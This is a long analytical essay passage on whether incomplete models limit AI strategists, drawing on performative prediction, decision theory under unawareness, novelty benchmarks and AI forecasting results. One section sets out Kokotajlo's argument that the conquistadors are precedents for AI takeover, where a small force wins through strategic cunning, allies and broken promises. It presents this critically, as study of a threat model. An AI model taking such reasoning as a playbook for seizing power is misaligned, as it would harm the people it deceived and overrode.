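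Convergence can be worse than endless swings. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, proved that a stable point can be the worst choice available, even when retraining leads straight to it. This could happen to a bakery with market stalls. Suppose that opening more stalls makes buying there a habit for more people, so that each of $n$ stalls takes £$75n$ a week, and that running them costs £$50n^2$ in total. With eight stalls, each takes £600 and the bakery makes £1,600, while ten stalls would make £2,500. But the bakery assumes that takings will stay at £600 a stall, calculates that six stalls would make £1,800, and closes two. Takings then fall to £450 a stall and profit to £900. When the bakery repeats the calculation with the new takings, it closes more stalls, and it goes on shrinking until it has almost nothing left.

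At each step the bakery found almost exactly the best plan for its model. The problem was that the model treated takings per stall as fixed, just as the bakery's pricing program had treated its rival's prices.

### Choosing which forecast comes true

A planner who knows how others will react to a forecast can avoid such traps. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) shows that a forecaster who knows exactly how a policymaker will respond can fully account for the response. The forecast then becomes one more action in the problem specification, with known consequences, and an ordinary solver can decide what to announce.

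A planner has a good deal of power when more than one forecast would come true if people believed it. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. Drivers avoiding a jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. Depositors all withdraw their money if they believe everyone else will, and all leave it in the bank if they believe nobody will. An official they trust can make either forecast true by announcing it.

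When several forecasts would each prove accurate, accuracy alone can't determine which one to make. Suppose depositors are so suggestible that a bank fails with exactly the probability an official announces. A forecast of 50 percent would be right on average but useless. Forecasts of 0 and 100 percent would both be right every time, but the bank would survive only if the official announced 0. Rewarding a program only for accuracy would not favor that forecast over the other, so somebody has to specify which outcome is better.

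Merton observed that war can work the same way. Two governments that believe war is inevitable treat each other's defensive moves as threats, build up their armies and make war more likely. A ministry that understood how its neighbour reacted might find an announcement, or a deliberate silence, that led both sides to expect peace. It could also mislead the neighbour, for example by letting it expect an attack in the north and move its troops out of the south. That forecast doesn't have to come true to be useful to the ministry, although the deception may work only once.

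A forecast also has to be believed to influence people. Palacio-Vera concludes that the obstacle to a correct public forecast in a society of trackers is the forecaster's credibility. If depositors discovered that the official would call any bank safe, they would stop listening and would no longer react as the official's calculation assumed.

### Learning how people react

A planner who knows how people will react to its forecasts can therefore use reflexivity, which would otherwise be an obstacle. Finding a stable point is fairly easy, since the planner can keep retraining on whatever data its latest model produces. Finding the optimum is harder, because the planner has to know what would happen under models it has never used. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the reaction and then choosing the best model according to that estimate. In some simple cases this needs much less data than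 trial and error, but the planner still has to try different forecasts on real people and watch what they do.

Even detecting feedback may require deliberately arbitrary predictions. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method in which a program ignores its usual model for some of the cases it sees. It divides those cases into groups, gives each group a fixed prediction, and swaps the predictions after about a thousand cases. If cases of one kind become more or less common depending on the prediction they receive, the predictions are probably changing behaviour. In simulations with 100,000 cases each, longer trials detected weaker feedback. When there was no feedback, the method raised a false alarm in up to 20 percent of runs.

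A bank that tried this would refuse loans to some people who could repay them. Kehrenberg and colleagues conclude that collecting real data on reactions could be very expensive or even unethical, and they know of no study that has built a dataset of reactions from real deployments. Researchers have tested their methods on invented data or on real records with an invented reaction added. The mathematics of performative prediction is therefore much more developed than the evidence about how people respond to particular forecasts.

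Another difficulty is that reactions can be slow. Traffic adjusts to a new navigation service within hours, but borrowers may take years to learn how a bank judges them. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no solution for a planner that has to wait for such slow reactions in the real world. The basic theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same reaction, regardless of when it is used. People who have learned from earlier forecasts, or who suspect an experiment, may react differently.

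This supports premise B3, that somebody has to collect the missing facts and can do so only as fast as events unfold. A company that makes millions of predictions a day can vary a few of them and try again the next day, but a ministry may get only one chance to see how a neighbouring country responds to a public forecast of war.

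## Events and actions the model does not contain

A planner that can't predict how people will react can still list the reactions it thinks possible, but sometimes the one that matters is not on the list. This is a different kind of ignorance from those in the earlier examples. A poker player doesn't know her opponent's cards, but she knows the odds of every pair, and Bayes' rule deals with her problem. The ministry wondering about its neighbour's missile knows the two possibilities but not their odds, and robust optimization helps with that. Both methods need a complete list of possibilities. The bakery's owner didn't have one when the driver went on strike, because the owner had never considered a strike.

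### Savage's omelet

The statistician Leonard Savage worked out the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty in *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published in 1954). *The Foundations of Statistics* introduces the theory with the example of a cook making an omelet, who has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide whether to use or throw away a sixth that may be rotten.

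| Act | If the egg is good | If the egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet, and five good eggs destroyed |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelet, and a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet, and a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet, and one good egg destroyed | Five-egg omelet |

The cook gives each state $s$ a probability $P(s)$ and each outcome a value $U$, known as its utility. She then chooses the act $f$ with the highest average:

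$$\max_{f \in F} \; \sum_{s \in S} P(s)\,U(f(s)).$$

Suppose an omelet is worth one point per egg and washing a saucer subtracts 0.2 points. The cook should use the bowl if the chance of a rotten egg is below 4 percent, throw the egg away if it is above 80 percent, and otherwise use the saucer. The calculation can't begin until somebody has supplied $F$, the list of acts, and $S$, the list of states.

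Savage expected objections and answered them by adding more states and acts. If the cook isn't sure that one rotten egg would spoil the omelet, she can split each state in two, according to whether it would. If she hasn't decided what to have for breakfast should the omelet be spoiled, she can replace "break into bowl" with several acts, including one in which she ends up having toast. These additions work for any difficulty the cook has thought of.

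Savage associates this approach with the proverb "Look before you leap". Taken to its extreme, it would require people to choose a single plan for the rest of their lives that covers every contingency. He calls this "utterly ridiculous" and adds that nobody can plan even a picnic or a game of chess that way. People have to work with small worlds, which leave most things out. *Making decisions in large worlds* defines a small world as one where you can always look before you leap, and a large world as one with some bridges that you can't cross before you come to them.

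Savage could not give a general rule for choosing a small world and thought the choice might be a matter of judgement and experience. In one of his examples, a man called Jones can buy a sedan or a convertible for $1,000, or keep the money. Each option looks certain but is a gamble. The convertible is a better buy if he manages to take a long holiday somewhere warm, and the cash is more useful if someone in his family falls ill. Jones has to decide how much of this uncertainty to include in his small world.

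Chess has no unknown rules, so Savage's complaint about planning a whole game is that it takes too much work. Faster computers let a planner handle larger "small worlds", but they don't supply anything the planner has overlooked.

### What search and evidence cannot add

Suppose the cook has never thought of using a saucer, and there is one chance in six that the egg is rotten. Breaking the egg into the bowl and throwing it in the bin are both worth 5 points. Using the saucer would be worth about 5.6, but she can't discover it by computing more, because she has already compared every act on her list.

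A different description of the actions could change this. A robot that plans in terms of hand movements could discover the saucer by search, because breaking an egg into one is a series of movements. A more detailed list of actions can turn a gap in the specification into a search problem, though usually an enormous one. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) points out that every possible proof technique can in principle be described in English, but a mathematician looking for a proof does not think of herself as searching through English texts. The robot would also need a model good enough to predict the result of a series of movements it had never tried.

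A planner with plenty of evidence can still reach the wrong conclusion if the model leaves out the event that caused it. Suppose bread arrives at café C a few loaves short on five mornings. The bakery's owner gives a 70 percent probability to the baker miscounting and 30 percent to the café miscounting. In fact, somebody steals from the van whenever it waits at the railway crossing, so all five shortages fall on mornings when the barrier is down, which happens one morning in five. If someone were miscounting, this coincidence would have a probability of one in 3,125. Because that probability is the same whether the baker or the café is miscounting, Bayes' rule leaves the owner's probabilities at 70 and 30 percent.

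If the owner had given theft one chance in a thousand at the start, its probability would now be 76 percent. But she gave it none, and Bayes' rule can only multiply a starting probability, so theft stays at zero however many loaves disappear. Her best clue that her list of explanations is incomplete is that both make the pattern so improbable, but this does not identify the missing one.

### Finding a missing action

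Halpern and colleagues studied a planner who knows that she may be missing some actions. In any situation she can choose to "explore", which changes nothing except that she may discover a new action. Let $D_t$ be the probability that her $t$-th attempt in a situation succeeds if all her earlier attempts there have failed and exactly one action remains to be found. The probability that she still hasn't found it after $T$ attempts is

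$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} (1-D_t).$$

The main result depends on whether the sum $D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + \dots$ is infinite. If it is, she can learn to do almost as well as someone who knew every action from the start, with a probability as close to one as she likes. No method can guarantee this if the sum is finite, no single attempt is certain to succeed, and the missing actions could improve on the known ones. The table shows three cases with one missing action.

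| Chance that attempt $t$ succeeds | Found within 10 attempts | Found within 1,000 attempts | Ever found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 in 100 | 10% | 99.996% | 100% |
| $1/(t+1)$ | 91% | 99.9% | 100% |
| $1/(t+1)^2$ | 45% | 49.95% | 50% |

In the last row, even if the planner knows that exactly one action is missing and what it is worth, she has a 50% chance of never finding it.

Even when success is possible, learning can take exponential time if the sum grows more slowly than the logarithm of the number of attempts. If the sum grows at least that fast, the learning time is polynomial. Halpern and colleagues' method explores each situation until the sum reaches $\ln(4N/\delta)$, where $N$ is an upper limit on the number of situations and $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of failure. With 100 situations, a 5 percent chance of failure and a constant 1 percent chance of discovery per attempt,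 the method requires about 900 attempts in each situation.

The chance of discovery stays constant when the planner tries random items from a finite set that she understands, such as combinations of a helicopter's controls. Halpern and colleagues contrast this with the search for a proof, where repeated failure suggests that no proof exists. Looking for a new way to win a war is probably more like searching for a proof, since the easy ideas tend to come first. The theory also requires the planner to know $D_t$, which a strategist could only guess.

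The theorem's standard is too high for the transfer argument, though. Premise T2 requires only that a machine find useful actions sooner than its opponents, which it could do even if neither side were sure of finding the best one.

Halpern and colleagues consider unknown states less troublesome than unknown actions, because the planner discovers a new state by reaching it and can then try the actions she knows. That is reasonable in a video game, but in other settings reaching the new state can itself be harmful. The bakery's owner discovered the strike only once it had begun, and lost a day's deliveries. A government might discover an enemy's new weapon in the same way.

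### Making room for a new event

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule in 2013 for someone who becomes aware of a new possibility. As *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) explains, the relative probabilities of the events she already knew about should stay the same. If $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ are her probabilities before and after, then for any two old events $E$ and $F$,

$$\frac{\pi_1(E)}{\pi_1(F)} = \frac{\pi_0(E)}{\pi_0(F)}.$$

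This is called reverse Bayesianism. Suppose the bakery's owner hears that thieves have been robbing vans and gives theft a probability of 20 percent before looking at her records again. The probability that the baker miscounts falls from 70 to 56 percent, and the café's falls from 30 to 24 percent, which keeps their ratio at seven to three. If she then applies Bayes' rule to the five shortages, the probability of theft rises above 99 percent.

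Karni and Vierø derived the rule from axioms about how people choose. According to *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025), a key axiom is that becoming aware of more possibilities doesn't change a person's attitude to risk. The rule applies only to old events that had some chance of happening. It also doesn't determine how much probability the new event should get, so the 20 percent for theft was the owner's own judgement. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) recounts that Karni and Vierø extended their approach in 2017 to people who expect to become aware of things they can't yet name.

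Sometimes the old ratio should change, because hearing about a possibility can be evidence. If the owner of café C suggests theft to divert suspicion from his own repeated miscounting, the bakery's owner should become more suspicious of him. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* raises this problem for strategic settings, where an opponent may choose what to make a planner aware of. For example, a government might leak plans for a weapon it never intends to build.

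### Games that change without warning

DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran a programme from 2019 to 2023 to build programs that could cope with surprises. Its summary, *SAIL-ON*, contrasts AI's mastery of chess and Go with its weakness when conditions keep changing, as they do for troops in the field. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) reports that ten teams built programs and six others devised the surprises, which they kept secret from the builders. This separation prevented designers from preparing their programs for surprises they had planned themselves.

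The tests used games such as Monopoly, Minecraft and Angry Birds, and tasks such as recognizing images. In each trial, a program first played under the normal rules, which then changed without warning and stayed changed. The program had to report the change and keep playing well. Holder and colleagues illustrate the eight types of change with chess. For example, the board might gain columns, the rooks and bishops might swap starting places, or captured pieces might return after a delay.

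*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) gives results for one Monopoly program. Each trial had 100 games against three simple opponents, and a change to the game was introduced at the start of one of those games. Without any change, the program won 76 percent of its games. Across nine categories of change, it detected the change 56 percent of the time on average, with a range of 32 to 90 percent. Its win rate after the change averaged 70 percent and ranged from 29 to 94 percent. The lowest rate is barely better than the 25 percent that each of four equal players would win.

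The program won 78 and 82 percent of its games in the two categories of change it detected least often, more than under the normal rules. Some changes probably made the game easier, and others may not have affected how it played. Holder and colleagues report that results across the whole research programme also did not depend directly on detecting the change accurately. Identifying the kind of change did not help much either. A good score after a change can therefore mean that the program adapted, or only that the change did not hurt its play.

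*Detecting and Reacting to Smart Home Novelties* (Holder, Eaves and colleagues, 2025) tested a program called OTACON, which had to tell from sensors in a house whether the occupant was cooking, sleeping or doing one of nine other things. To detect changes, OTACON calculates how improbable each new reading is under its model of the house and looks for a lasting jump in that improbability. The changes, such as visitors arriving or the sensors in one room failing, came between days 30 and 50 of a 200-day record. OTACON did better than an existing method on all eight types of change, and sometimes better than it had done before the change. The changes that were hardest to adapt to were often the easiest to detect, because performance dropped so sharply.

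### Who extends the list faster?

People also work from incomplete lists of events and actions. The bakery's owner forgot about strikes, and surprise attacks succeed because generals overlook possibilities. Premise B2 is correct that models of wars and markets leave out important events, but this puts a machine at a disadvantage only if people are quicker to notice what is missing and add it.

In one direct comparison, people did better than programs. *NovPhy* (2023) uses Angry Birds, in which the player destroys pigs by firing birds from a slingshot. It combines eight changes, such as inverted gravity or a fan that blows objects sideways, with five physical tasks. The test included people and 11 programs, seven of which learned from experience and received a signal when the change arrived. Holder and colleagues summarize the result as "humans are still superior". However, three of the other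 four programs followed handwritten rules, the fourth played at random, and none of the 11 had the general knowledge of a modern language model.

*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of seven language models. The models worked at a computer's command line on jobs ranging from processing files to machine learning. For each job, an automated procedure took a successful solution, found something the solution relied on, such as permission to write to a certain folder, and changed it without telling the model. The procedure kept the new version of the job only if the old solution failed and another one worked. The table shows the results on the largest of three sets, which has 140 pairs of jobs.

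| Model | Jobs completed normally | Jobs completed after the change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% |

Performance on the normal job did not reliably predict how well a model adapted to a change. GPT-5.4-mini did better than DeepSeek-V4-Flash before the change and much worse after it. Scores dropped as much as they did partly because the procedure selected changes that broke a working solution. It also favored GPT-5.5, because it kept only jobs that GPT-5.5 had completed at least once both before and after the change.

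The models often came across evidence of the change but failed to work out what was wrong. The weaker ones tended to repeat the failed approach and give up early. Telling the models what had changed restored much of the lost performance, so much of the difficulty was in completing the specification. But Singh and colleagues found that training on changed jobs improved performance on new ones, which suggests that developers can reduce this weakness.

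GPT-5.5 is no longer the best model available. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, suggest that a machine can now build a list of possible events and actions from nothing faster than most people can, at least in a small, orderly world. But in ARC-AGI-3 it is clear from the start that the rules are unknown, while the models at the command line began with assumptions that had usually been right. An experienced general also begins with such assumptions, and may be just as slow as those models to give up a method that has always worked.

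## Strategy without an accurate long-range model

Gaps in a model do the most harm to someone who plans far ahead and can't change course. Lee's imaginary invasion planners must know about enemy morale and secret weapons beforehand because they will stake everything on one plan. A strategist can also take small steps and correct them quickly, choose a plan that does tolerably well under many models, collect resources that are useful in most futures, or take control of things that are hard to predict. Each of these approaches still needs a model, though usually a smaller one. Many arguments that specification is the bottleneck overlook them and assume that all strategy means committing to one long-range plan.

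### Acting first and correcting quickly

The bakery's owner wants to know what to charge for buns, which cost her £1 each to make. At a price of £$p$ she would sell $400 - 100p$ a day, but she doesn't know this formula. She starts at £2, which makes a profit of £200 a day, and adds 10p each week for as long as her profit rises. It reaches £225 at £2.50 and slips to £224 at £2.60, so she goes back to £2.50, which is the best price. She found it after six price rises, without learning the formula.

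She did need a trustworthy measure of profit, and customers who would forgive a week of overcharging. She couldn't choose a ten-year lease this way. The method also fails if quick results are misleading, as the bakery's weekly profits were when its rival copied its prices a week late. An enemy can create misleading results by letting an army's first small advances succeed to lure it into a trap.

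Machines can correct themselves faster than people can. This is a large advantage in an online auction that runs thousands of times an hour, but a much smaller one in an alliance whose results take five years to appear.

### Plans that suit several futures

The owner also has to replace her oven, and she has no idea what fuel will cost over the next ten years.

| Oven | Yearly cost if gas is cheap | Yearly cost if electricity is cheap |
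|---|---|---|
| Gas | £10,000 | £20,000 |
| Electric | £18,000 | £12,000 |
| Dual-fuel | £13,000 | £14,000 |

Robust optimization picks the dual-fuel oven because its worst-case cost is the lowest. A rule that limits regret, the extra cost compared with the oven that would have been best, picks it too. The dual-fuel oven can cost her at most £3,000 a year more than the best choice, while either of the others could cost her £8,000 more. She needs no forecast of fuel prices, and it doesn't matter that she can't return the oven.

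She does need the list of futures and the cost of each oven in each of them. An enemy, unlike the weather or the fuel market, will look for a future that she left out. If a defence holds against the ten attacks its planners thought of, the enemy has a good reason to invent an eleventh. Testing a plan against a long list of futures is mostly search, so a machine should do it much better than a ministry's staff could, but extending the list is harder.

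### Resources and options

A trader can pay £12,000 to rent a stall next to an unfinished office block for a year. The stall will bring in £20,000 if the offices fill up and nothing if they don't, and she thinks the two are equally likely. If she signs now, she loses £2,000 on average. If she pays the landlord £1,000 for the right to sign in three months at the same rent, when she will know whether the offices have filled, she gains £3,000 on average. She needs to know what the stall would be worth and that the news will come in time, but she doesn't have to predict whether the offices will fill.

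The gain depends on the landlord having agreed to the rent in advance. If he had seen the tenants arrive and then asked for £20,000, she would have gained nothing by waiting. Money, allies and spare capacity have the same weakness. They are useful in most futures, so rivals may compete for them. Rivals may also feel threatened. If a government builds up its forces for no particular purpose, its neighbour may believe it has one and arm in response.

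Options also run out. Reserve troops can go anywhere until they are committed, and money can't buy experienced officers in the week they are needed. A strategist still needs a model to know which resources will convert into what, and how fast.

### Controlling what nobody can predict

*Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes Freeman Dyson's paraphrase of a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann: stable processes can be predicted, and "All processes that are unstable we shall control." For example, someone can balance a broom upright on one hand without knowing which way it would fall in ten seconds.

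Let $x_t$ be the broom's distance from balance, and suppose that it doubles at every step if nobody intervenes. An error of one millimetre then becomes more than a metre in ten steps. If the person corrects by $k$ times the error they see, then

$$x_{t+1} = 2x_t - k\,x_t = (2-k)\,x_t,$$

and the error shrinks for any $k$ between 1 and 3. A person who wrongly believed that errors grow by only half at each step, and corrected by 1.5 times what they saw, would still keep the broom up. So control can work with quite a bad model.

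But it has to be prompt. If each correction responds to the error one step earlier, the equation becomes

$$x_{t+1} = 2x_t - k\,x_{t-1},$$

and no value of $k$ works. (Solutions of this equation combine two growth factors that always add up to 2, so the two can't both be smaller than 1 in size.) A slow government can therefore fail to steady a crisis even if it understands the crisis perfectly well and pushes in the right direction.

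Control also requires a way to influence the outcome. A bakery can sign a year's contract for flour at a fixed price instead of forecasting the price, because the miller gains from the contract too. An enemy has no reason to make such an agreement and will work against attempts to control the outcome.

### Three conquerors who knew little

In the early sixteenth century, Hernán Cortés overthrew the Aztec empire in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro overthrew the Inca empire in Peru, and the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortes, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* presents these conquests as evidence that a small force can conquer a large region with only a modest advantage. Cortés landed with about one soldier for every thousand in the Aztec capital. Afonso usually had about a thousand European troops and was outnumbered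 in most of his battles.

Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, wrote the essay to argue against the view that an AI could take over the world only if it were stronger than everyone else combined. He thinks that better technology explains part of the conquerors' success. But he doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and gone home. He attributes the rest to cunning in strategy and diplomacy. The conquerors knew very little about the places they invaded, but they still judged well whom they could win over and when they could get away with breaking their word.

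The conquerors did have a model, though only a general one of how conquests go. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, Portugal had been taking ports around Africa for more than a century, and Pizarro's methods resemble those of Cortés. The Incas had never met invaders like them, so they did not expect Pizarro to kidnap their emperor. This advantage is enough to satisfy premise T2 of the transfer argument, which requires a planner only to be better than its opponents.

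They also relied on the knowledge of local allies. Kokotajlo later estimated that these allies made up 98 percent of Cortés's army, even while he was still fighting the Aztecs. The allies knew the country and its quarrels, so Cortés could rely on their knowledge instead of his own. A strategist who can recruit people with good local models can manage with a weaker model himself, though he has to judge whom to trust. Allies also make the 500-warriors comparison harder to interpret, since much of the fighting force was local in either case.

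Afonso planned to hold the key ports of the Indian Ocean and keep everyone else from trading. The monsoon reverses direction twice a year, so merchants there sailed on a predictable yearly circuit. He needed to know where their ships had to go, but he could succeed without knowing much about the states that sent them.

Several readers objected that disease mostly explains the conquests in America, where smallpox and other European infections killed a large part of the population. Kokotajlo replied that disease doesn't explain Afonso's victories, and that even a 90 percent loss of population would only reduce the odds against the conquerors from, say, 10,000 to 1 down to 1,000 to 1. His critics think a society that loses nine people in ten also loses its chain of command, and perhaps 99.9 percent of its power, which would reduce the odds to 10 to 1. They disagree about how fast a state's power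 falls as its people die, and other cases of sudden population loss could help settle the question.

Before he read further, Kokotajlo wrote down some of his expectations in *Predictions questions about conquistadors*. He guessed that armour, horses and steel weapons had mattered more than guns, and that disease had hurt the Incas mainly by reducing their armies and setting off a civil war. He later read three long histories and concluded that his original claims were right. In the talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that he knew much more by then but hadn't changed his overall opinion. However, he was judging his own argument, and his explanation still includes a large element of luck, because the invaders did not cause the civil war.

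The other serious objection is that Kokotajlo studied only winners. If fifty small expeditions set out and each had a 6 percent chance of toppling an empire, three would succeed on average, and their leaders would look brilliant. Kokotajlo answers that three such conquests from one small corner of Europe within a few decades can't be a coincidence. He had looked for a third because the first two led him to expect one. That is decent evidence of a common cause, but the cause might be ships and steel, and Pizarro's campaign is hardly independent of the one he copied. Readers who suggested Robert Clive's takeover of Bengal as a further example added another winner. A fair test would need a list of all such expeditions, including the failures.

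The case is also evidence against expecting such an advantage to last. Later Inca forces, who had got used to horses, won more of their open battles against the Spanish. In the 1850s, Japan faced Western powers that had much better technology, and it modernized in time to avoid conquest. Both examples fit the shrinking-edge version of the bottleneck thesis, in which a strategist's advantage fades once opponents have similar tools. But the Incas took years to adjust, and by then they had lost most of their empire.

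### How far ahead forecasters can see

Forecasting tournaments show how accurately anyone can predict world events, and how far ahead. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues scored thousands of probability estimates and called the people who did best "superforecasters". Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study, led by Tetlock's colleague Barbara Mellers, in which superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

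Accuracy falls with range, but skill made the useful range five times as long. In Barak and Edelman's weather example, by contrast, far better measurements extend the forecast by only a few days. Either political events within a year are less chaotic than the weather, or the ordinary forecasters were far from the limit of what can be predicted. We can't tell from the study whether skill still helps at ten years.

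AI systems now forecast short-range events as well as the best human forecasters, or nearly as well. ForecastBench, an ongoing test, combines dataset questions, generated automatically from series such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts, with market questions, taken from prediction platforms where people bet on or estimate the outcome of events. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For the best one, from a company called Cassi AI, a test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41, which means the data can't rule out equality but don't establish it. The institute also warns that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them.

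Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim, though the firm sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the answer. The firm objects that the people in the 2024 sample worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although superforecasters do better in teams. It also suggests that the programs may be copying market prices. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, an earlier model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown.

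In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) compared the entrants with those prices. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by 11 August, and 442 of those with enough resolved market questions did worse than the price they were given. None clearly beat it after Dominus allowed for the number of tests, since about 26 of 527 entrants with no real skill would pass an ordinary 5 percent test by luck. The superforecasters' median did not clearly beat the price either. But a ministry trying to predict how its neighbour would respond to a blockade usually has no market price to start from.

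Metaculus, a forecasting website, keeps its human benchmark current and hides the humans' answers from the bots. It reports that in spring 2026, ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answered the same 99 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the whole series of scores. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals won.

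| Season | Bot team's score | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

In the spring, the professionals did better than the bots on 64 percent of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot, but by the summer only four did.

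On September 5, 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants. Other AIs came second and fifth. In July, Metaculus forecasters had given a bot a 15 percent chance of winning the cup, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Jeffrey Liang, working alone in Texas, built the winning AI and says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters, and the human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best.

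### Speed, judgement and questions about actions

None of this looks much like searching through possible plans. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, credits the programs' speed and capacity. A program can do a week of his research in half an hour, and Preseen's once read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. He still rates human judgement above a machine's, but has come to think that people often use judgement in place of analysis they don't have time to do. The programs are building a better model by reading more, which counts against the idea that only slow human effort can fill in a specification. However, people had already gone out and collected most of what the programs read.

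Hindustan Times notes that human forecasters already use AI for research, so the cup was partly a contest between programs and people assisted by programs. The near-tie is what one would expect from premise B4 of the bottleneck argument, which holds that a machine strategist must beat people with good tools. It may not last, though the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have predicted that AI will never meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because people are already close to the limit of what anyone can know. Astral Codex Ten expects the next year or two to show whether they are right. If the programs level off at their current performance, such events probably can't be forecast much better, but a large lead over people would show that human skill had been the limit.

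All these results concern the near future. The cup covers four months, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that the questions resolved so far on that benchmark are skewed towards the shortest ranges. Testing programs on old questions would be quicker than waiting for new ones to resolve, but *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such studies, questions their reliability because information about the outcome can leak into a program's research.

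A strategist has to ask conditional questions, such as "Will the neighbour attack if we move our troops?", as well as ordinary ones, such as "Will the neighbour attack this year?" Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, the AIs of the time did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Even a correct answer can mislead the strategist about the effect of moving troops. If a government tends to move its troops when an attack is already likely, attacks can be more common after troop movements even if the movements help to prevent them.

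The institute is studying this with Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization. A researcher can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on from there many times to see what that decision caused. In a real crisis, nobody can see what a different decision would have led to, so a program could give bad advice for years without anyone being able to tell from its forecasting record.

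Both human forecasters and forecasting programs also seem to do badly when the world changes fast. Metaculus instructs its own bots to put extra weight on the status quo, which is good advice most of the time. But people and programs with excellent records have underestimated AI progress year after year. Some experts treat this as a single mistake repeated across many correlated questions. Either way, a strategist cares most about the turning points, where favoring the status quo fails.

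### Long tasks

Acting on a plan for weeks takes more than forecasting. The research nonprofit METR measures the length of the tasks that AI models can complete, counted as the time a skilled person needs to do them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated these measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

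Completing a task of that length does not show that a model can plan that far ahead, because the model may finish it in an hour and starts with a description of what to do. METR also reports its figures at a fixed success rate, usually 50 or 80 percent. If a model completes half of all 40-hour tasks and is equally likely to go wrong in any hour, it succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 13 hours, and 99 percent of the time only on tasks of about 35 minutes. A programmer can discard a failed attempt and run it again, but for a strategist about to take an irreversible step, the 35-minute figure is the relevant one.

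The progress is also uneven. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that companies train models most easily on work such as coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. METR's new suite adds tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding what is worth testing is part of specifying a problem, so the test-design result supports the harder-part version of the bottleneck thesis, which holds that describing a problem is harder than solving it.

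Ramez Naam, one of the writers whose complexity argument Branwen set out to answer, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests with mechanical scoring select tidy tasks and leave out the mess of real work. His evidence now includes data from inside OpenAI, where the length of research task that models could handle at an 80 percent success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. This comparison may understate progress, because employees choose which tasks to hand over and may hand over harder ones as the models improve.

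METR's measure is based on how long a task takes a person, so it provides little evidence about a model's advantage over people with similar tools. A person using the same model might finish a week's work in a day, and might also notice when the model has misunderstood the assignment.

### Competing for money

Betting markets come closer to strategy, because bettors profit only by knowing something the others have missed. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market, which was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. FutureSearch, another forecasting company, made 6 percent on $100,000 over the summer of 2026. Like Cortés, both are examples of winners, and nobody has published the results of everyone who tried.

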